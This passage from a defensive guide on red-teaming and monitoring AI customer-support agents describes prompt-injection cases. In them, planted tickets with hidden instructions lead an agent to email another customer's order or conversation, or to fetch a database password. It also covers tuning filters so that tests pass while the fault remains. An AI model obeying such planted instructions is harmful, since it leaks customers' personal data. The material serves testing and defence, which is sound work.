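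The platform companies could close the gap sooner. A company that runs a customer's agents can record what they do and create a copy to attack, which removes much of the set-up a monitoring vendor would need from the customer. If OpenAI carries out its plan for Frontier, a team that builds its agent there may get both testing and records without choosing separate products. OpenAI would then supply the model, run the agent and grade its security. Promptfoo's open code reduces this conflict of interest somewhat, because outsiders can inspect its attacks and grading rules and run them without Frontier.

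Independent testing companies are becoming harder to find. Agent Security Index lists six commercial red-teaming platforms, and these deals involved three of them. It lists no larger owner for the other three, Mindgard, Adversa AI and Gray Swan, but they all sell runtime protection as well. A buyer who wants a tester that doesn't also sell defences may have to hire a consultancy or run a free scanner.

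## How to connect tests before release with monitoring after it

Whichever tools the shop buys, its testers and the people who monitor its live traffic have to share their findings. A fault that the testers confirm should lead to a fix, a regression test, and sometimes an alert on live traffic. When the people monitoring traffic find a suspicious trace, the testers can turn it into a new attack for the next scan.

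### From a finding to a repair, a test and an alert

In the shop's scan, Ana's planted ticket got the agent to email Carl's order to her in three of ten attempts. The developers fix the order tool so that it compares the order's owner with the ticket's sender. They then turn the attack into a regression test and rerun it after later changes to check that the fault hasn't returned.

This fault needs three tests. First, the developers should send a request for Carl's order straight to the order tool under Ana's identity. No model is involved, so one attempt gives a definite result. Second, they should send the planted ticket, in several wordings, through the whole agent, because another tool, such as an invoice search, might reveal the same address. Third, they should check that Ana can still get her own order, because a fix that refuses everyone would otherwise pass.

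A finding can also become an alert if the failure leaves a clear mark in the trace. OWASP's testing guide has a support-desk example similar to the shop's, in which a ticket contains an instruction in white text to fetch the main database password. The guide pairs this attack with a rule that checks whether the agent calls the password tool and then any tool that sends data outside. The rule needs only the log of tool calls, so it would work on production traces too. The shop's equivalent is the alert that compares the order's owner with the ticket's sender. After the repair, this alert should fire only if someone removes the check or finds a way around it, so otherwise it takes up nobody's time.

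Other findings make poor alerts. Many ordinary marketing emails contain invisible text, so an alert on white text would fire whenever a customer forwarded one. The shop could count these tickets without paging anyone.

To check the new alert, the developers can remove the fix from a test copy, turn on monitoring and send the planted ticket again.

### From a suspicious trace to a test

Suppose the monitoring tool shows that the agent emailed a customer's whole conversation, including her phone number, to an address that isn't hers. The customer had forwarded a message in which a supposed courier asked for a copy of the correspondence. The ownership check didn't prevent this, because the agent looked up only her own order. The scan had missed the fault because none of its tickets contained a forwarded message.

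The shop first has to deal with the leak and save the trace before its storage period ends. A tester can then turn the trace into a test:

1. Replace every real name, address, phone number and order number with an invented one, and the courier's address with a mailbox that the testers control.
2. Set up the test copy with the versions and permissions recorded in the trace, and send the ticket several times.
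3. Repeat the attack on the current version, which may have changed since.
4. Vary the wording, the supposed sender and the place of the instruction, and add the resulting family of attacks to the next scan.

The replacements have to keep the relationships in the original, so a customer who appears in the ticket, the order and the outgoing email needs the same invented name in all three. The tester should also preserve the language, the spelling mistakes and the position of the courier's request, since any of them may affect whether the attack works. Software that masks names and numbers can miss other identifying details, such as a complaint about a pram for triplets in a small village, so a person should read the result.

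If the attack no longer works after these changes, the tester may have removed something it needed, or the attack may work only occasionally. Twenty failed attempts are still consistent with a success rate of up to about 14%.

Suspicious traces that turn out to be harmless are also worth keeping. For example, a real courier may ask for a parcel number, and the agent should be able to give it. Once the personal data is replaced, that ticket belongs in the set of ordinary requests that every new version has to handle.

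### The record that both sides need

A tester can reproduce a production failure only if the trace records which version of the application produced it. A scan's findings need the same information in the same form. For the order fault, the shared record might look like this:

```
fault:         order tool returns another customer's order
application:   release 4.12
model:         provider's dated version, not just the product name
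prompt:        system prompt 57
tools:         look_up_order 9 (account can read all orders)
               send_email 6   (can write to any address)
documents:     help articles as of 2 October
filters:       injection filter 3, blocking switched on
attack:        planted ticket, hidden line below the signature
outcome:       3 of 10 attempts; order 90002 in tool log and email
follow-up:     repaired in look_up_order 10; regression test 31; alert 8
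```

The release number alone isn't enough to connect test results with production monitoring, because an administrator can widen a tool's permissions without releasing new code, and the provider can update a model without changing its product name.

The shop can also use the tool's version to decide how far back to search its stored traces for earlier leaks. If version 9 of the order tool went live in March, the search should start with traces from that date.

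### A release gate for the support agent

A release gate is a rule in the build process that stops a release when a test result crosses a limit. Running every attack after every small edit would be slow, so the shop could divide the work like this:

| When it runs | What it contains | What stops the release |
|---|---|---|
| After every change | 15 direct requests to the tools and the document index; 20 known attacks, five times each; 30 ordinary tickets | A confirmed leak, or more than two ordinary tickets that the agent gets wrong |
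| Before every release | 1,000 tickets with new attacks, then about 1,600 more in which a model rewrites failed attempts | A confirmed leak, or a lesser fault above its limit |
| When tools or permissions change | Two people testing the complete agent for two days | Any serious fault that nobody has repaired |

"Every change" has to include edits to the system prompt, filter settings and permissions, even if the code stays the same. The small set should also run every night, in case the provider has updated the model.

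People need to test an agent's new tools because existing attacks don't use them. If the shop lets its agent change delivery addresses, all 20 known attacks may fail as before because none of them tries to change an address. OWASP tells testers to report such gaps as findings. It also tells them to attack the step where a human approves an agent's actions. For example, if a clerk has to approve large refunds, the testers could send forty routine requests and see whether the clerk reads the forty-first.

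A single confirmed case of cross-customer access should block the release. One leaked address can put someone in danger, and an attacker can repeat a rare success. OWASP also warns against dismissing a severe outcome because testers saw it only rarely. If Carl's street name appears in Ana's email, a text search is enough to confirm the leak. But automated judges raise false alarms, so if only a language model has flagged the email, the release should wait until a person has read it.

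A maximum failure rate makes more sense for lesser faults, such as a reply that quotes a harmless part of the system prompt. The shop might accept this in up to 5% of attempts, provided it sets the limit before it sees the results. Under OWASP's test for acceptance, a team weighs the severity of the harm against the likelihood of the attack, and may also consider how quickly it would respond to an alert. A quick response can stop a refund before it leaves the bank, but it can't recall an address that has already been sent by email.

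OWASP also advises teams to keep the attacks whose risk they have accepted, in case circumstances change. For example, an attack that gets the application to quote its system prompt becomes more serious if someone adds a manager's refund code to that prompt.

A run that ends in errors must not count as a pass.

### How random output makes a gate unstable

The same version of the agent can pass the gate in the morning and fail it in the afternoon. Suppose the limit for a lesser fault is 5%, which allows one success in 20 attempts or ten in 200. If the attempts are independent, the gate makes these mistakes:

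| True success rate | Mistake | With 20 attempts | With 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Stops a version that is within the limit | 6% of runs | 0.3% of runs |
| 10% | Passes a version that is over the limit | 39% of runs | 0.8% of runs |

Running ten times as many attempts makes both mistakes rare, but it helps much less when the true rate is close to the limit. If the true rate is exactly 5%, about six runs in ten would pass even with 200 attempts. The difference between 4.9% and 5.1% doesn't matter in practice, so the team might have a person judge any result near the limit instead of passing or failing it automatically.

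Randomness also affects the zero-tolerance rule. A planted ticket that works three times in ten will fail in all five of its attempts 17% of the time. Developers can exploit this unintentionally by rerunning the gate whenever the agent fails. An unrepaired agent has a 60% chance of passing at least once in five runs. A confirmed leak should therefore block release until somebody changes the agent. For lesser faults, developers should count the attempts from all runs together.

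Weak repairs are harder to catch. Suppose a developer adds a sentence to the system prompt and the attack's success rate falls from 30% to 2%. Five attempts now miss the fault 90% of the time, and the developer needs about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it.

### What the gate would cost

The cost depends mostly on the number of model calls. Suppose the agent makes three calls per ticket, the judge makes one, and writing each new attack takes one more. At assumed prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, a call with 4,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens costs 1.5 cents.

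| Test | Tickets per run | Model calls per run | Cost per run | Runs per month | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small set | 130 | 520 | $7.80 | 40 | $312 |
| Broad scan | 2,600 | 13,000 | $195 | 2 | $390 |

The monthly total is 46,800 calls and $702. Agents that make more calls per ticket, or use more expensive models, would cost proportionally more.

If each ticket takes 5.5 seconds, restoring the copy takes another 20 seconds, and ten copies run in parallel, the small set takes about six minutes and the broad scan almost two hours. Writing and judging the attacks would take additional time.

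At an assumed $1,200 per person per day, one round of human testing costs $4,800, nearly seven times the monthly bill for model calls. Reading 100 transcripts from each broad scan takes another three hours and twenty minutes, at two minutes per transcript. Only people can notice that the new address tool has no tests, but a team that wants to save money will be tempted to cut the human work first.

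### What "continuous red-teaming" means in practice

Vendors use "continuous red-teaming" to mean automated attacks that run on a schedule or after each change, with new attacks added over time. The term doesn't mean constant attacks on the live product.

ASAPP (2026), which sells AI agents for customer service, announced a service under this name on 19 May. It has built Promptfoo into its model evaluation process and screens for more than 50 types of vulnerability, including indirect injection through poisoned documents and leaks between customers' sessions. According to ASAPP's *Beyond alignment* (2026), the company runs thousands of tests and tracks the attack success rate for every model update. When its system or outside researchers discover a risky prompt, ASAPP can add it as a template, so later runs test a whole category of attacks and not just the original wording. The shop needs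 the same exchange between monitoring and testing.

Both documents are marketing, and neither includes a success rate, a measurement of the judges' mistakes or a comparison with the previous process. ASAPP calls the attack success rate a "deterministic view" of its security, but the rate comes from random outputs and depends on the judge. The company also says automated graders remove human bias. They may apply instructions more consistently than people, but they make their own errors. ASAPP's security chief claims in the announcement that the system fixes weaknesses automatically in real time. The longer account describes how the company adds new tests, but not how any automatic repair works.

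ASAPP doesn't specify whether its attacks run against copies or live systems. Live systems are worth attacking at least occasionally, because a copy may lack a code path like the one at fault in Instagram's account recovery, have narrower permissions, or contain different documents.

The risks go beyond unwanted refunds and emails. An instruction that testers plant in a live help article can affect real customers who ask about the same subject. Hundreds of hostile test tickets can distort the shop's quality scores, use up the guardrail's request limit and lead staff to investigate an attack that isn't real. An adaptive attacker model is especially hard to contain, since it may obtain a real customer's order when told to obtain "another customer's order".

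A limited live test avoids most of this. The shop could add the invented customers Ana and Carl to the production database and have Ana ask for Carl's order by its exact number once an hour. If the check is missing, the test leaks only Carl's invented address. The test must not issue refunds, write to memory or plant documents, and an engineer should be able to stop it at once. All other tests can run on the copy.

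The people watching live traffic need to be able to recognise these tickets. Palo Alto Networks added a header, a label attached to each request, to identify traffic from its red-teaming product. Monitoring tools can use it to keep tests out of their ordinary statistics. The agent and its filters shouldn't receive the label, because they might treat a marked request differently from a customer's. The shop also needs to make the label hard to forge, or an attacker could copy it and have his tickets dismissed as tests. Ana's tickets should still trigger the alert when they succeed, with a note that they came from a test, because otherwise the hourly test wouldn't check the alert.

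### How a filter can pass the tests and leave the fault

A gate gives developers a reason to make its tests pass, and changing a filter is often the quickest way. Suppose 12 of the 20 known attacks on the shop succeed, most of them by hiding an instruction below the signature. A developer adds a filter that deletes everything below the signature and blocks suspicious phrases taken from the remaining attacks. All 20 attacks now fail, so the pass rate rises from 40% to 100%. But the order tool still returns any order to anybody, so a customer can still get order 48213 by asking for it in ordinary words.

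The developer used the 20 attacks to design the filter, so they can no longer measure how well it protects the shop. OWASP similarly says that resistance to reworded attacks mainly stops people who are playing around, and that a team shouldn't count on it when the harm is severe enough for an attacker to make an effort.

Several precautions make the gate harder to pass this way. Testers can keep some attacks hidden from the developers and write new ones before each release. They can also run the known attacks with the filter switched off. If the 12 attacks succeed again, only the filter protects Carl's address. The filter would also delete an order number that a customer had typed below her name, and the 30 ordinary tickets help testers catch such errors.

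Templates like ASAPP's reduce the problem but don't remove it, because a template that varies the wording of a hidden instruction still won't include an open request. The broad scan should therefore start from the forbidden result, such as Ana getting Carl's address, and search for any way to produce it.

### What the guidance asks for

OWASP and NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, publish voluntary guidance. OWASP asks teams to retest after a fix, to rerun the tests regularly and at least before deployment, and to update the attacks as techniques and circumstances change. A manual from OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* project divides a red-teaming exercise into eight phases.

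NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", an organisation evaluates and documents a system's security and monitors its behaviour in production. Under "manage", it plans for monitoring after deployment, including incident response and changes to the system. A 2024 companion document on generative AI suggests red-teaming to assess resistance to attacks such as prompt injection.

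NIST sets no maximum attack success rate and doesn't certify products against the framework. ASAPP's claim that its results align with the framework and the OWASP Top 10 means that it has matched its tests to their headings, so a customer still needs to know what the tests found.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest legal duties only on systems that it classifies as high-risk and on the most capable general-purpose models. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and changed its dates.

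| Duty | Who has it | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing (Article 9) | Providers of high-risk systems | Tests before the system goes on the market, against metrics and thresholds set in advance | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | Providers of high-risk systems | Resistance to outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change the system's use, outputs or performance | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
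| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Providers of high-risk systems | A documented system and plan for collecting and analysing data on performance throughout the system's lifetime | Sources differ |
| Adversarial testing (Article 55) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Documented attacks on the model, to find and reduce systemic risks | 2 August 2025 |

The December 2027 date applies to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) includes recruitment, creditworthiness and education among its examples. The August 2028 date applies to products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. A high-risk system that reaches the market before its date generally falls under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems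 intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act (European Commission) connects testing with monitoring by requiring providers to use data from monitoring after sale to evaluate further risks throughout the system's life. The article calls for "probabilistic thresholds" but gives no numbers, so providers have to choose and justify their own. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the security provisions for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

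The date for monitoring under Article 72 is less clear. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, records that the article began to apply on 2 August 2026 to high-risk systems in certain regulated products. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* puts compliance with the high-risk obligations in December 2027 and August 2028. The disagreement is possible because of how the Act is worded. In Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended provision on dates, the delay covers parts of Chapter III. Article 72 is in *Chapter IX*, so it falls under the Act's general date of 2 August 2026.

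The later dates are probably right in practice. The delayed parts of Chapter III include the rules that classify a system as high-risk and the requirements that Article 72 monitoring covers. Until those apply, providers have little compliance to monitor. The Commission's guidance on the monitoring plan, including a template, also isn't due until 2 September 2027. Still, a medical device maker shouldn't treat this as settled without legal advice.

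Article 55 has a different purpose. Its duty falls on the company that provides the model, and concerns dangers that could spread widely through the EU market. That company's tests wouldn't reveal the fault in the shop's order tool, and they don't replace any tests the shop has to do. Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, according to *AI Act Documents*, an online copy of the law. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500.

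The shop's agent, which answers questions and pays refunds, is probably not high-risk under the EU AI Act. That could change if the shop used it to decide which customers may pay in instalments, since assessing creditworthiness is on the Act's Annex III list. If the shop operates in the EU, it has had to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system since August 2026. EU data protection law also covers the addresses in its orders, however the AI Act classifies the agent. Since 2018, that law has required appropriate security, including a process for regularly testing whether it works where appropriate.
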